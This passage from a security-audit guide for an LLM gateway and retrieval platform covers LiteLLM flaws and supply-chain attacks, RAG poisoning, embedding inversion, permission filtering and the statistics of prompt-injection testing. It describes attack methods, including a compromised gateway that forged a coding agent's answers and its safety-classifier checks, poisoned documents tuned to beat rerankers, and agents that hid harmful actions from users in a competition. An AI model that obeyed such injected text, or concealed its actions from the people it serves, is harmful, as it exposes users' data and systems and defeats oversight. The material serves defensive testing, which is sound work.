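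The content filters, which LiteLLM calls guardrails, had a similar weakness. Administrators can write their own filters in Python. The page for testing filters rejected code that contained any word on a list of forbidden words, but X41 got past the list. The function that installed filters for real use had no such list and ran new code immediately, as Obsidian and Wiz both reported. LiteLLM restricted the function to administrators in February and replaced the word list with a stricter sandbox in April.

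Wiz found the flaws by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search the source code for features that pass user input to something that executes it. This is source-sink analysis of conventional code, and an audit firm could repeat it on any open-source gateway within a short engagement.

The audit also has to check that the filters work. Testers can stop the filter service and send an invented medical report to see whether the insurer's gateway blocks it, as PayPal's gateway would.

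### Secrets in logs and separation between teams

A gateway that keeps its prompt log private can still leak credentials into other records. LiteLLM disclosed in March that some custom filters returned the entire request, which the gateway then wrote into its spending records and performance traces. The request could include callers' keys in plain text, visible to anyone with access to the monitoring system. LiteLLM lists the duration as "unknown". A tester would have found the leak the same day by sending a request with a fake, easily recognised key and searching every log and monitoring tool for it.

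Separation between teams needs the same kind of direct test, because a restriction on the settings page may not take effect everywhere. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* lists enforcement of tool sets attached to teams, organisations and users among its highlights. Customers on earlier versions should check whether their assignments had any effect. At the insurer, the testers could assign a harmless tool to the injury team and try to call it with a household handler's key.

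### Token and spending limits

A limit on requests per minute is weak by itself because prompts vary in size. Sixty requests a minute add up to 360,000 tokens if each prompt has 6,000 tokens, or 12 million if each has 200,000. The auditor should check that the gateway also limits tokens and the length of answers.

Budgets can leak because LiteLLM records the cost of a request only after the answer has gone back. If B is the budget, n the number of requests in progress when spending reaches it, and c the highest cost of one request, then:

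total spending < B + n × c

If 100 simultaneous requests costing up to €0.30 each arrive when a €50 budget is almost spent, the bill could approach €80. A gateway can avoid this by reserving the estimated cost of each request in advance. Large companies also run several copies of a gateway at once. If three copies each kept a separate count, a €50 budget would allow about €150. Accurate budgets across several copies are one of the two stated main themes of LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, so testers should run this test on a staging system with as many copies as production.

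Upgrades can change what a limit covers. In version 1.94.0, a user's personal budget also applied when they used a team's key. LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* reversed this. Only team budgets now apply to team keys, and the setting that used to turn off the old behaviour no longer has any effect. An insurer that relied on personal budgets could have lost that protection in a routine upgrade, even though the settings page still showed the same budgets. An auditor can test this by giving a user a budget of a few cents, spending it with a personal key, and then continuing with a team key.

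Gateway limits do not apply to a stolen provider key, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider. The insurer's embedding traffic also bypasses the gateway. Both cases require a spending cap and an alert in the provider's own account.

Demand for stolen access is high. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents during October, and three more by 3 November. It links the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which intruders run models at the victim's expense. The insurer's daily limit of €500 would keep its loss to roughly €1,000 if somebody reads the alert the next morning.

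### Dependencies and releases

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built a release. The attackers left LiteLLM's source code untouched and instead planted a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build process did not specify a Trivy version, so on 24 March it downloaded the malicious one, which stole the token for publishing to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

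The attackers then published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* notes that one file in 1.82.8 used a Python mechanism that needs no explicit import, so it ran even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, though LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the software up to 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected. Veria Labs reviewed the previous 20 versions, and LiteLLM reported no sign of tampering.

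A review of the release process could have caught the unpinned scanner and its access to the publishing token. The insurer's auditors had no authority to examine that process, but they could have checked how the insurer installed LiteLLM. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package of the program and its dependencies, were safe because the image specified an exact version of every dependency.

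The image did not protect against the October attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when somebody published the master key for one of LiteLLM's internal systems in a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and gave access to all the company's code. The attacker then used this token to collect two engineers' tokens.

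LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a device in its office to approve each release. It had relaxed the rule that week to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Arghire (2026) also reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the malicious packages reached both PyPI and Docker users. They stayed up for an hour and 43 minutes on PyPI and two hours and 40 minutes on Docker.

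LiteLLM initially wrote that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. Wang later conceded that the owner's token alone could have switched off the release restrictions, which undermines that claim. The decisive audit step was to try logging in with every key that anyone had marked as exposed, which took little effort.

After March, LiteLLM started signing its Docker images and telling customers to verify the signatures. But in October, the company's own release process built and signed the malicious version. A valid signature proves where a release came from, so it doesn't protect customers if an attacker controls the release process.

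A rule to wait a week before installing new releases would have avoided all three malicious versions, but it would also delay security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out an exploit from a public patch before users have upgraded, and it now distributes the most severe fixes through a private registry first. The July attacks began ten weeks after the patch, so a week's delay would have done no harm, but attackers may be faster next time. The insurer should wait a week for ordinary releases, make an exception for urgent fixes, and find out whether it can use the private registry.

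Trail of Bits recently finished a review of LiteLLM under a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM planned to release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks. Open-source projects may find it easier to find flaws than to fix them. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek_OSTIF offered vLLM a free review, and a maintainer replied that the project most needed people to help fix the issues.

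### Ordinary web security, with an unusual prize

These attacks exploited missing permission checks, injection into databases and commands, weak password storage, default keys and a stolen publishing token. None required manipulating a model, and nearly all the faults would have been familiar to a web security tester in 2010. Obsidian Security, which had found similar faults in other AI software, describes much of the field as "inheriting old web bugs". An insurer that can afford only one specialist to examine its gateway should hire an experienced web tester who reads code.

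That tester would still need to learn what the product does, because several of the worst faults were in functions that an ordinary web application lacks, such as tool-server previews and filters written by administrators. The tester might otherwise skip these functions because they look like AI features.

To demonstrate the consequences of a break-in, Obsidian connected Claude Code to a model through a compromised LiteLLM gateway. When the developer typed a greeting, a malicious callback replaced the model's answer with an instruction to run a command. Claude Code ran the command on the developer's computer, which gave the attackers control of it. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier approves each action, but the request to the classifier went through the same gateway, and the callback altered it too.

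Obsidian carried out this attack in its own demonstration, after first taking full control of a vulnerable gateway. Still, the attack limits the comparison with ordinary web security. An intruder on a typical web server can steal data and deface pages, but one on a gateway can also send instructions to every agent behind it. Training a model to resist prompt injection does not help, because the attacker writes the answer after the model has finished.

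Auditors can test for this without breaking into anything by replacing the gateway in staging with a server that returns scripted answers. Some of the answers contain false policy terms or unauthorised tool calls, and the auditors watch what the connected applications do. The insurer's assistant would pass on the false terms, and the claims handler would have little reason to doubt them. An agent should refuse the tool calls because of limits enforced on its own machine, or ask a person for approval through a channel the gateway cannot alter. If the insurer's developers use coding agents through the same gateway, the audit should include those agents.

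## Examining a retrieval platform

The retrieval platform keeps the insurer's documents for years and selects which ones to use in answering each employee's questions. The testers can examine it by sending marked documents through it and checking what happens to them at each stage.

### A test for each stage

| Stage | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Send an email with hidden text and a passage that imitates a wiki page | The store records the true source, and its text matches what a person would see |
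| Splitting | Import a long, restricted letter and inspect every passage | Each passage carries the letter's source and permissions |
| Embedding | Record network traffic during an import | Text goes only to the approved embedding service |
| Storage | Connect to the vector index and its backups from an ordinary account | Both refuse |
| Retrieval | Ask the same question from accounts with different permissions | The search returns only passages the account may read |
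| Answering | Ask a question that a planted document answers falsely | The answer follows the official source, or the page shows who wrote the document it used |
| Deletion | Delete a marked document and repeat the question | The document disappears from index and caches within the promised time |

Auditors can check the table against the security meta-model by Nouyep and colleagues, which divides retrieval systems into 11 modules, some of them optional. The table lacks two of these, conversational memory and agent orchestration. If the insurer's assistant remembers earlier questions, the testers should treat that memory as another document store. Other optional modules cover knowledge graphs and images, and the insurer would need the image module if it indexed customers' photographs of damage. The meta-model has no module for deletion, so an auditor who used only the meta-model could miss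 the last row of the table.

Of the 38 attacks in the accompanying catalogue, 16 enter through documents. The catalogue comes from 43 publications, so that count partly reflects what researchers choose to study. It also lists attacks one at a time, so it does not show combinations such as the insurer's hostile email and chat page that loads images.

### The Ask Astro audit

Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) is an early published audit of a retrieval platform. Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions for users of Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. It draws on official documentation, user-submitted code, Stack Overflow threads and GitHub issues, which are public bug reports with comments. When someone asks a question, a model rewords it twice, and the app searches a Weaviate database using all the versions. Other models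 then sort and filter the results, and another writes the answer.

| Finding | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through deleted source material | High | Design limit |
| Poisoning through GitHub issues | Low | Two coding errors in the import |
| Query injection in the database client | Medium | Coding error in Weaviate's Python library |
| Prompt injection in the rewording step | Low | Missing limits around a weakness that code cannot remove |

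Ask Astro did not remove deleted forum posts from its database, so the chatbot could go on using them. An attacker who knew the import schedule could use several false accounts to post a discussion just before an import and delete it just afterwards, leaving it available to the chatbot but no longer visible to forum moderators. Ask Astro also gave forum comments the same authority as official documentation. Its only safeguard was to skip Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower. Trail of Bits attributes the gap mainly to Ask Astro's purpose as an example for other developers, though anyone who copied the example would have had the same problem.

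Trail of Bits found two errors that made the chatbot's stored text of GitHub issues differ from what a visitor to GitHub saw. It calls the finding "split-view poisoning", a term for the slightly different problem of changing a web page after a system's designer has decided to include it. One error was in the code that removed boilerplate. The code deleted everything between the first appearance of one phrase and the last appearance of another, so a commenter could hide the preceding discussion by repeating the closing phrase. The other error was in the code that joined an issue and its comments into one text, with plain headings for title, date and author. A comment that imitated those headings looked like a separate issue, and its writer could attribute it to an employee of Astronomer, the company behind the chatbot. Developers often try to protect a chatbot by favouring statements from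 the vendor's own staff, and this forgery would defeat that protection. A later change to the code fixed the errors.

**Query injection.** Weaviate's library was supposed to stop quotation marks in a user's text from ending the text part of a database query. It mishandled a quotation mark after two backslashes, so whatever followed became part of the query. An attacker could use this to read a second collection in the same database, but not to change data. Ask Astro's documents were public, but a company that kept its internal and public chatbots' documents in the same database could have exposed the internal ones. Weaviate's developers have fixed the library.

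**Rewording.** A user could make the rewording model produce many questions or a very long text, which would raise the bill or exhaust the account's limits. The rewordings only helped the search, so false answers were not a risk. Trail of Bits classed this finding, like the two above, as an implementation fault. That is only partly right, because a developer can easily cap the number and length of the rewordings, but no code can guarantee that the model ignores the user's instructions.

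Three of these findings lead to tests at the insurer. The testers can send an email that imitates the header of an internal memo, put quotation marks and backslashes in every search field, and ask a question designed to produce a very long rewording. Deletion needs a longer test, described at the end of this section.

### Recovering text from embeddings

After import, the insurer's letters exist as both text and vectors. Vectors look meaningless, so a company might assume it can safely keep them after deleting the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested that assumption on two commercial embedding models and an older open one.

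They used a method called vec2text. One model produces a first guess at the text from its vector. The attacker then computes the guess's vector, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the wording. The researchers allowed up to five corrections. Training the OpenAI version on 8.8 million web passages took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

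| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records, so the figure may overstate the risk to an insurer. Many probably followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model can complete with little help from the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a comparison without the vectors, so the results do not show how much the vectors contributed. A passage from a medical report would also be several times longer and probably harder to recover word for word. But a thief might need only the name and the diagnosis,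 and the study did not measure how often these details were recovered.

Attackers no longer need to train a model first. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method that needs only the stolen vectors and the ability to send text to the embedding model that produced them. Anyone with an OpenAI account can send text to OpenAI's embedding models.

Developers can add random noise to the vectors, though this may make search results worse. Another proposed defence is to multiply every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

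At most companies, the auditor should first check whether the vector database stores each passage's text next to its vector, as these databases often do. A thief could then read the text without having to reconstruct it from the vectors. The index therefore needs the same access rules, encryption and retention periods as the original documents.

### Permission checks before and after the search

Vector search ranks passages by similarity, whether or not the person asking may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a store shared by several tenants, meaning separate customers or departments. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of their probes returned another tenant's data. They define secure retrieval with two conditions:

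results = { d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here q is the question, u the user, d a document, θ the minimum relevance, and P the access policy. In practice, the important factor is when the platform applies P.

A retrieval platform can enforce a user's permissions before or after the search. To filter before the search, the platform sends the permissions to the database along with the question, and the database searches only the passages that the user may read. To filter afterward, the database returns the closest passages from the whole store, and the application removes any that the user may not read.

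Filtering afterwards is easier to build, but the forbidden passages have already left the database, and a bug in the filter or a careless log entry can expose them. It also loses good answers. Suppose a handler may read a share p of the store, the search returns k passages, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. The chance that the filter removes everything is:

(1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 10, the handler would get no passages for about 82% of questions. Real handlers would get empty results less often because they mostly ask about their own claims, but the problem gets worse as the store grows. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that can filter during the search.

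Published results on leakage appear to conflict. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a result in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of ordinary queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested the stored memories of AI assistants, found that forbidden items reached the model in 82% of 100,000 prompts when there was no permission check, but never with either filtering method. The results are compatible if the 86.1% counts passages that left the database before the filter removed them. An auditor should therefore record where a forbidden passage appeared, because a leak that reached only the application is less serious than one that reached the model.

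The memory study also found that checking permissions before searching did not make the search miss more permitted items. Filtering afterwards did equally well, but the test was easy because there were only eight distracting items for 20 places.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that filtering results after retrieval is not enough by itself. In its example, a claims officer may read claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The system filters on permissions stored with each passage, checks the results again before passing them to the model, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the store. This design would suit the insurer, which could keep injury files in their own index. The insurer should not use a model to decide who may read what. In one comparison cited in the survey, an AI filter that judged users' roles had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with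 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed rule.

### When a permission changes after indexing

Suppose a handler moves from injury claims to household claims. The personnel system removes the old access the same day, but the retrieval platform copied the list of permitted readers onto every passage when it indexed the files. Until someone updates those copies, the handler can still get answers from injury files. One large claim could have hundreds of passages, and an update that fails halfway would leave some of them readable to the handler.

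Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, blame this kind of delay on keeping vectors and permissions in separate databases. They put both in one PostgreSQL database and tested it with 50,000 documents. Changes took effect together, and leakage between tenants fell to zero. According to the survey, the starting rate was only 0.2%, or about two of 1,000 queries, so the test is better evidence about the design than about how often such leaks occur.

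The insurer could instead store only the claim number with each passage and look up the handler's current claims for each question. If a handler changed jobs, their access would then change without an update to the index, but every search would depend on the claims system being available.

The testers need to check new permissions as well as withdrawn ones. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of what AI agents may do with other systems, sets out suitable pass criteria. After someone withdraws a user's access to a document, a new query from that user must not return it, and the index and other users' permissions must stay the same. After someone grants access, a new query must return the document, but the user must not gain the right to edit it or to read other collections.

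### Two users and two documents

A small test can cover most of these problems. The testers write two letters, one about a household claim and one about an injury claim, that are identical except for the claim number, a marker string and the proposed settlement. Anna, who handles household claims, may read only the first letter, and Ben, who handles injury claims, may read only the second. Both ask the assistant, "How much does the customer propose as a settlement in the letter of 3 March?"

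| Account | Household letter: HERON-5207, €4,318 | Injury letter: PLOVER-8814, €7,926 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Must appear | Must not appear |
| Ben | Must not appear | Must appear |

The letters share their wording so that both match the question almost equally well and the result depends on permissions. The question leaves out the markers because embedding models may handle random strings badly. The sums matter because the model might reveal a letter's content without copying its marker.

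The "must appear" results are as important as the others. If Ben cannot find the injury letter, its absence from Anna's answer might only mean that the import failed.

The testers look for PLOVER-8814 in three places after Anna asks her question:

- **The database's results.** If the marker appears only here, the platform filters after the search. The report should mention this as a weakness, though Anna has seen nothing.
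- **The prompt in the gateway's log.** The permission check has failed, even if the answer does not mention the letter. A differently worded question might bring it out.
- **The answer.** Anna has received a stranger's data.

Next, the insurer withdraws Ben's access to the injury letter. He immediately repeats his question in both the old conversation and a new one, and again after the next scheduled update. The marker should be missing from every new set of search results. The testers also check whether the platform resends the earlier passage to the model as part of the old conversation's history. Finally, the insurer gives Anna access to the letter, and its marker should then appear for her.

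If the insurer serves several companies from one platform, the testers can repeat the exercise with one account and one letter per company. They should also use the quotation-mark trick from the Ask Astro audit to try to reach another company's collection.

### Poisoned documents under realistic conditions

Permission checks do not protect a handler who is allowed to read a false document. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) made this danger well known. According to Schneider's summary in *RAG security* (2026), five documents written for one question could produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, even in a store with millions of texts. The attacker had to know roughly what the question would be. The documents had to be similar enough to the question for the search to find them, and convincing enough to change the answer.

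The early experiments left out parts of a modern platform. Many platforms now have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and puts the candidates in a better order. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect with 500 factual questions and five poisoned documents for each. The search found 100 candidates, and the reranker chose five for the answering model, Llama3-8B.

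| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS, which calls the true answer outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

In the new attack, a language model writes a short, confident paragraph that begins with the false answer, supports it with plausible detail and stays on the subject. An attacker with a copy of the reranker can then improve the paragraph's rank by changing about 1% of its characters. A single document of this kind succeeded 58.6% of the time.

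An ordinary reranker may not provide the protection shown in the table, because Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 examples from the same kind of data. They also describe adding the question to every candidate document, so that documents already containing it gained no advantage. The system may also have been easy to attack, since it answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly without any poisoning.

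Splitting documents into passages can also weaken a poisoning attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question remained in its best passage after splitting. With the smallest passages, the median PoisonedRAG document kept 32%, well below the 70% it needed to get past the reranker reliably. Documents written to survive splitting kept 81%. An attacker may not need to write documents that way, because a short email might fit in a single passage.

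The choice of model also affects how often attacks succeed. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attack scenarios on five models, and successes ranged from seven (46.7%) with GPT-5.3 to 14 (93.3%) with Llama 4, though 15 scenarios is a small sample. Combining vector search with keyword search cut the success rate of one step of the attack from 38% to zero. That attack needed the search to find two planted documents together, so the result may not apply to an attack that needs only one.

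### Filters that recognise the test

Several products and research systems try to detect poisoned passages before the model reads them. Yang and colleagues tested two published defences against their strongest attack. RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 69.2%, and TrustRAG cut it to 48.0%. Answering 100 questions took 25 minutes with RobustRAG, 17 with TrustRAG, and just over three with neither.

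Evaluations of other filters have reported near-perfect detection, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust those results. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of each poisoned passage, so a filter can do well by spotting the repeated question without detecting any false content. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still found 93% of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they examined used poison containing the question.

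Twelve of the 21 also did not report how many genuine documents the filter removed at its working settings. On financial documents, the first stage of TrustRAG missed under 1% of the poison but removed 66.5% of the genuine passages, which would make an assistant nearly useless. Kumar and Sahaym used only 40 test questions per collection and no reranker, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere, but the insurer's testers should measure both kinds of error on its own documents.

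Testers can plant one false document, then five, keeping the reranker and all other settings as they are in production. Some of the documents should contain the expected question and others should not. For each document, the testers record whether the search found it, whether the reranker kept it and whether the answer changed.

For questions about policy terms, the insurer can limit the search to the wiki, which outsiders cannot edit. This is a better defence than any of these filters. The chat page should also show the source of each passage as recorded in the database, because an attacker can put any author's name on a document.

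Employees can still pose a threat. *ConfusedPilot* (Mandy, 2024) describes University of Texas research in which anyone able to save a document where Microsoft 365 Copilot could find it could influence Copilot's answers. The effect sometimes lasted for a while after the document was removed.

### Checking that a deleted document is gone

Research offers little help with verifying deletion. *Protection Is Not One Event* found that papers on takedown requests and the right to erasure measured outcomes such as copied text or refusals to answer, but did not demonstrate that the source had been removed. A refusal is weak evidence of removal because the passage may still be in the index, where a different question might retrieve it.

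The testers can use the same two letters to test deletion. They delete the injury letter from the mailbox, wait as long as the insurer's rules allow, and look for it in three ways: by its identifier in the index, by a search for its exact wording, and by asking the assistant the original question from Ben's account, with his access restored. None of these should find it. They also check that the household letter still appears for Anna, because a broken index would return nothing for either letter.

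They then check for other copies, including extracted text, cached answers, summaries, the gateway's log and backups. Backups usually expire on a schedule, so the insurer needs a way to delete the letter again if it restores a backup. How long the model providers keep any copies depends on their retention terms.

Automatic deletion cannot help if nobody deletes the original. Trail of Bits warned that forum moderators do not share a chatbot developer's goals, and recommended that people also review the database itself. Similarly, the insurer's mailroom may have to keep a hostile email as evidence in a dispute, so staff need a way to remove it from the index while leaving it in the mailbox. The testers should try this, then run the next scheduled import and search for the marker again, because the import may add the email back.

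## Measuring attacks that succeed only some of the time

The permission and deletion tests should give the same result every time, because ordinary software decides the outcome. Prompt injection is less predictable because a model usually picks each token with some randomness. The insurer's assistant might ignore a hostile email on one attempt and follow its instructions on the next. Because one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack does not work, the testers have to repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds.

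### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the testers try one hostile email 50 times without success. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If an attack email fails in all of 50 independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 6%. An email that works one time in 25 would fail all 50 attempts about 13% of the time.

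| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A related formula gives the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in n tries:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and testers need 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Within a few weeks, claims handlers might ask 100 questions that retrieve the same email, so the insurer should take a 2% attack seriously.

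The cost estimate in the scope was based on 200 attacks tried 20 times each. If all 4,000 attempts failed, the average success rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%, but one attack could still work 10% of the time, because such an attack fails 20 times in a row with probability 0.12. A sensible plan is to try every attack a few times, then use most of the attempts on those that came closest to working.

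### When attempts are not independent

The arithmetic does not hold if the insurer's gateway caches answers, because 50 identical prompts might then produce one answer from the model and 49 copies of it. The testers should turn the cache off while they measure the model.

It also fails if attacks with very different success rates are averaged together. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test of five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts at each would almost certainly have achieved all five. Some of the tasks must therefore have had success rates far below 57%.

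The most important exception is an attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the email. Each version is a different attack with a different p, so the testers' 149 failures put a bound on p for the email they tested but are little help in estimating it for the attacker's next version.

### What the testers should record

A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it.

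| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, for the target, the attacking model and the judge | Changing any of them can change the rate |
| Settings, including randomness, reasoning mode and caching | Repeated answers may be copies, or more varied than in production |
| System prompt and retrieval settings | Developers may edit them between tests |
| Number of attempts, and what counts as one | The same results can give very different percentages |
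| Rule for success | A partial leak may or may not count |
| Exact text of each attack | Small edits can matter, as with the Comet exploit that seemed to need its spelling mistakes |

In the insurer example, the attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If the search retrieves the hostile email for 30% of questions, and the model obeys it in 10% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 3% of all questions. The 10% rate is the right one for comparing two models, and the 3% rate is the right one for estimating the risk to the claims department.

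The definition of success matters just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round of Gray Swan's public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but the official attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those replies also passed the concealment test. The insurer should not require concealment for a data leak, since the data is exposed whether or not the agent conceals the leak. Some tools use scoring rules that produce higher success rates. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, that testing software by default counts a partial leak as a breach and excludes attempts that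 ended in an error from the rate.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the competition, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A vendor could accurately quote whichever figure suited it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published research. One study had reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. But its own method was counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the rival got only one answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also asked an old Llama 2 model a set of supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with high randomness and no jailbreak. It complied at least once with 83% of them.

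Testers also need to rerun an attack after it succeeds. They notice an attack because it worked, perhaps by luck, so that first success should not count towards the attack's measured success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

### Automated testing, step by step

Open-source tools such as promptfoo, PyRIT and garak can run thousands of attack prompts automatically, often with one model attacking, another as the target and a third judging the result. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates promptfoo on a small chatbot that the security firm built with a deliberate flaw. The chatbot could fetch company documents and send email, but was meant to do so only for administrators. The application told the model each user's role and relied on it to refuse everyone else.

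1. The tester describes the application, including its users, its data and what it must never do. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls this the most important part of the configuration, because both the attacks and the judging depend on it.
2. The tester selects plugins, which generate attacks on particular weaknesses, and strategies, which determine how to deliver them. NVISO chose three plugins for access control.
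3. The attacking model writes prompts to suit the application. One posed as a new employee in procurement who needed a price list.
4. The tool sends each prompt to the target and stores the reply.
5. The judging model reads the reply, decides whether the attack succeeded, and gives a reason.
6. With an iterative strategy, the attacking model sees what happened and tries again.
7. A person checks the verdicts.

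Step 4 is more complicated for the insurer because the tool has to put the text in an email, wait for the import, and then submit a question from a handler's account.

NVISO's chatbot initially passed 93.33% of its tests. Manual review found a break that the judge had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. With an iterative strategy, it was 73.3%. These percentages imply only 15 test cases, so the judge had caught one of two breaks. Breaks rose from two to four with the iterative strategy, an increase that chance could easily explain.

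The judge also flagged the procurement reply because it appeared to contain the price list. The reply alone does not show whether the chatbot fetched the file or made up its contents, but a log of tool calls would. An auditor with the source code could have seen that it contained no permission check, and would not have needed a success rate.

### When the judging model is wrong

The judge's errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures as successes.

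| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. The tool would report a success rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct the reported rate, using a sample of answers that people have labelled. If r is the reported rate, c the share of successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then:

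true rate = (r − f) / (c − f)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. But when successes are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the testers estimated f from their sample as 4% instead of 5%, they would calculate a true rate of 2.2%. Having a person read every flag is usually better. At a minute each, 585 flags take about ten hours, though the ten missed successes would remain undetected among the other 9,415 attempts.

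Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 64% chance of being marked successful at least once in 20 tries. If 200 such attacks were each tried 20 times, about 128 would appear to have succeeded.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. The study tested four judging models on the results of jailbreak attacks, using more than 6,000 answers labelled by people. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest, which relied on taking many samples, became the weakest after correction for false alarms. The study also reports that the judges did little better than chance. This result may not apply to all answers, because the researchers labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals.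 However, the flagged answers are the ones an auditor has to sort.

A different judge might give a different success rate for the same answers. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), the choice of judge affected the results in 22 of 25 attack categories. Testers can ask a tool's developers for evidence of how accurately it judges answers. For example, garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes measuring how many of a detector's flags are correct and how many successful attacks it catches, with confidence intervals.

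The insurer can avoid most of this trouble because the invented claims contain unique markers. If a marker reaches the testers' server, the attack worked, and the testers don't need a model to judge the result. A judge model is still useful for the harder task of deciding whether an answer misstates a policy, but the testers should label a sample of those answers themselves.

### A thesis that tested three configurations

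Jannawar (2026) built a complete pipeline of this kind for a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. The pipeline's library has 279 prompts, drawn from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and research papers. Jannawar ran the prompts against three versions of a chatbot on a locally hosted model. Configuration A had a basic system prompt, B had a longer one with explicit instructions to resist injection, and C added a document store to B.

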